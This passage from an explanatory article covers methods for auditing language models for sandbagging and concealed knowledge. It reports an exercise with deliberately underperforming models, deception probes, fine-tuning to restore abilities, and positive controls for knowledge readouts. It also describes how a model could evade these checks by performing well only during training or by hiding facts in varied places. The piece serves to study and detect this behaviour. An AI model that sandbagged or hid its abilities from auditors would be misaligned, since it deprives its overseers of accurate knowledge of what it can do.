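| Activation probes for deception | High scores for Cedar, nothing useful for Oak | Some false alarms |
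| Training on one correct example of the task | Restored both | Sometimes improved |
| Training on examples of other tasks | Improved Cedar but not Oak | Sometimes improved |
| Training not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement |

The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to put their results above the other evidence, partly because of the false alarms. The rules barred the other team from training its models against the probes, so the exercise doesn't show how well the probes would work on a model that had been trained that way.

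In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. They repeatedly trained the suspected model on one example of a stronger model solving a task, then measured its performance on the whole task. One worked example can't teach a model hundreds of scientific facts or programming techniques, so a large improvement suggests the model already had the ability. Cedar improved so much on so many tasks that the auditors became 96% confident it was sandbagging.

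The auditors ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training had evidently done more than remove the sandbagging. Training also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly, one more than before.

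Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. They caution that models built with passwords may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own. A model that can detect when it is being trained might perform well on the training tasks and still underperform elsewhere. The exercise had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so it can't provide reliable error rates.

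### Checking that the test could have worked

The most useful safeguard is a positive control, which means running the same test on something that should give a positive result. The Japanese card test does this for people. If an examinee's skin doesn't respond to the card he has just memorized, the examiner can conclude very little from the lack of a response to the ring.

With a language model, the auditor can mix the questions it denies being able to answer with questions about facts it admits knowing. The admitted facts should be about equally obscure, and the questions should have the same format. The auditor can then estimate *k*, the share of the denied facts that the model recognizes:

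*k* = (*denied* − *unknown*) / (*admitted* − *unknown*)

The terms on the right are the rates at which the readout finds the correct option for facts the model denies knowing, facts it doesn't know, and facts it admits knowing.

If the readout finds the right option for 85% of the admitted facts, 30% of the unknown ones and 33 of 100 denied ones, the model recognizes an estimated (33 − 30)/(85 − 30), or about 5%, of the denied facts. With only 100 questions, the readout's true success rate on denied facts could plausibly be as high as 42%, so the model might recognize up to 22% of them. This result is still fairly informative. But if the readout had found the right option for only 45% of the admitted facts, the same 33% would be compatible with the model recognizing about 80% of the denied ones. Without the admitted facts as a positive control, the auditor could not tell these cases apart.

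The calculation assumes that the readout would detect a denied fact as easily as an admitted one, which may be false if the model has learned to treat one subject differently. The auditor can make the control harder by instructing the model to deny facts it normally admits knowing, then checking that the readout still finds them. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise tested their deception probes in a similar way, by telling each model to underperform and checking whether the scores rose. Oak's didn't, so they disregarded its probe instead of taking its low scores as a sign of honesty. Denial on instruction doesn't reproduce concealment that comes from training, but testing it exposes a readout that fails to detect even the simplest kind of concealment.

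A second measure helps if it fails for different reasons. Combining brain waves with skin conductance improves the test on people. Gamer and Berti suggest this may be because the random errors in the two measures partly cancel out, because some people respond more on one than on the other, or because each reflects a different mental process. If two measures each miss 40% of people who have the knowledge, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16% of them. But an examiner who acts on either measure will also get more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of ignorant examinees, and these errors are also unrelated, nearly 10% will be flagged.

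Two probes on the same layer of a model are likely to fail together, so it would be better to combine an activation readout with a forced-choice test. In Dingeto's study, below-chance answers revealed a model that had learned to suppress the recognition signal. Decoders like those of Reisizadeh and colleagues could also detect knowledge that a simple readout misses.

If these checks find nothing, the auditor can try to restore the knowledge. Following Deeb and Roger's design, the auditor divides the denied facts at random, trains the model on half of them and tests it on the other half. The auditor does the same with a comparison model that never learned any of the facts. If the suspected model's accuracy on the untrained half rises from 30% to 70%, while the comparison model's rises from 30% to 35%, the suspected model almost certainly still had the knowledge. If both rise to 35%, it is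 much more likely that the knowledge was never there or has gone, but this isn't certain, because Deeb and Roger expect their method could fail on a model that hides each fact in a different place.

The auditor also has to know the right answers to half of the questions, so the method can't be used to discover an unknown secret. Training on another subject is a possible substitute, but it would have missed Oak, which hid only one ability.
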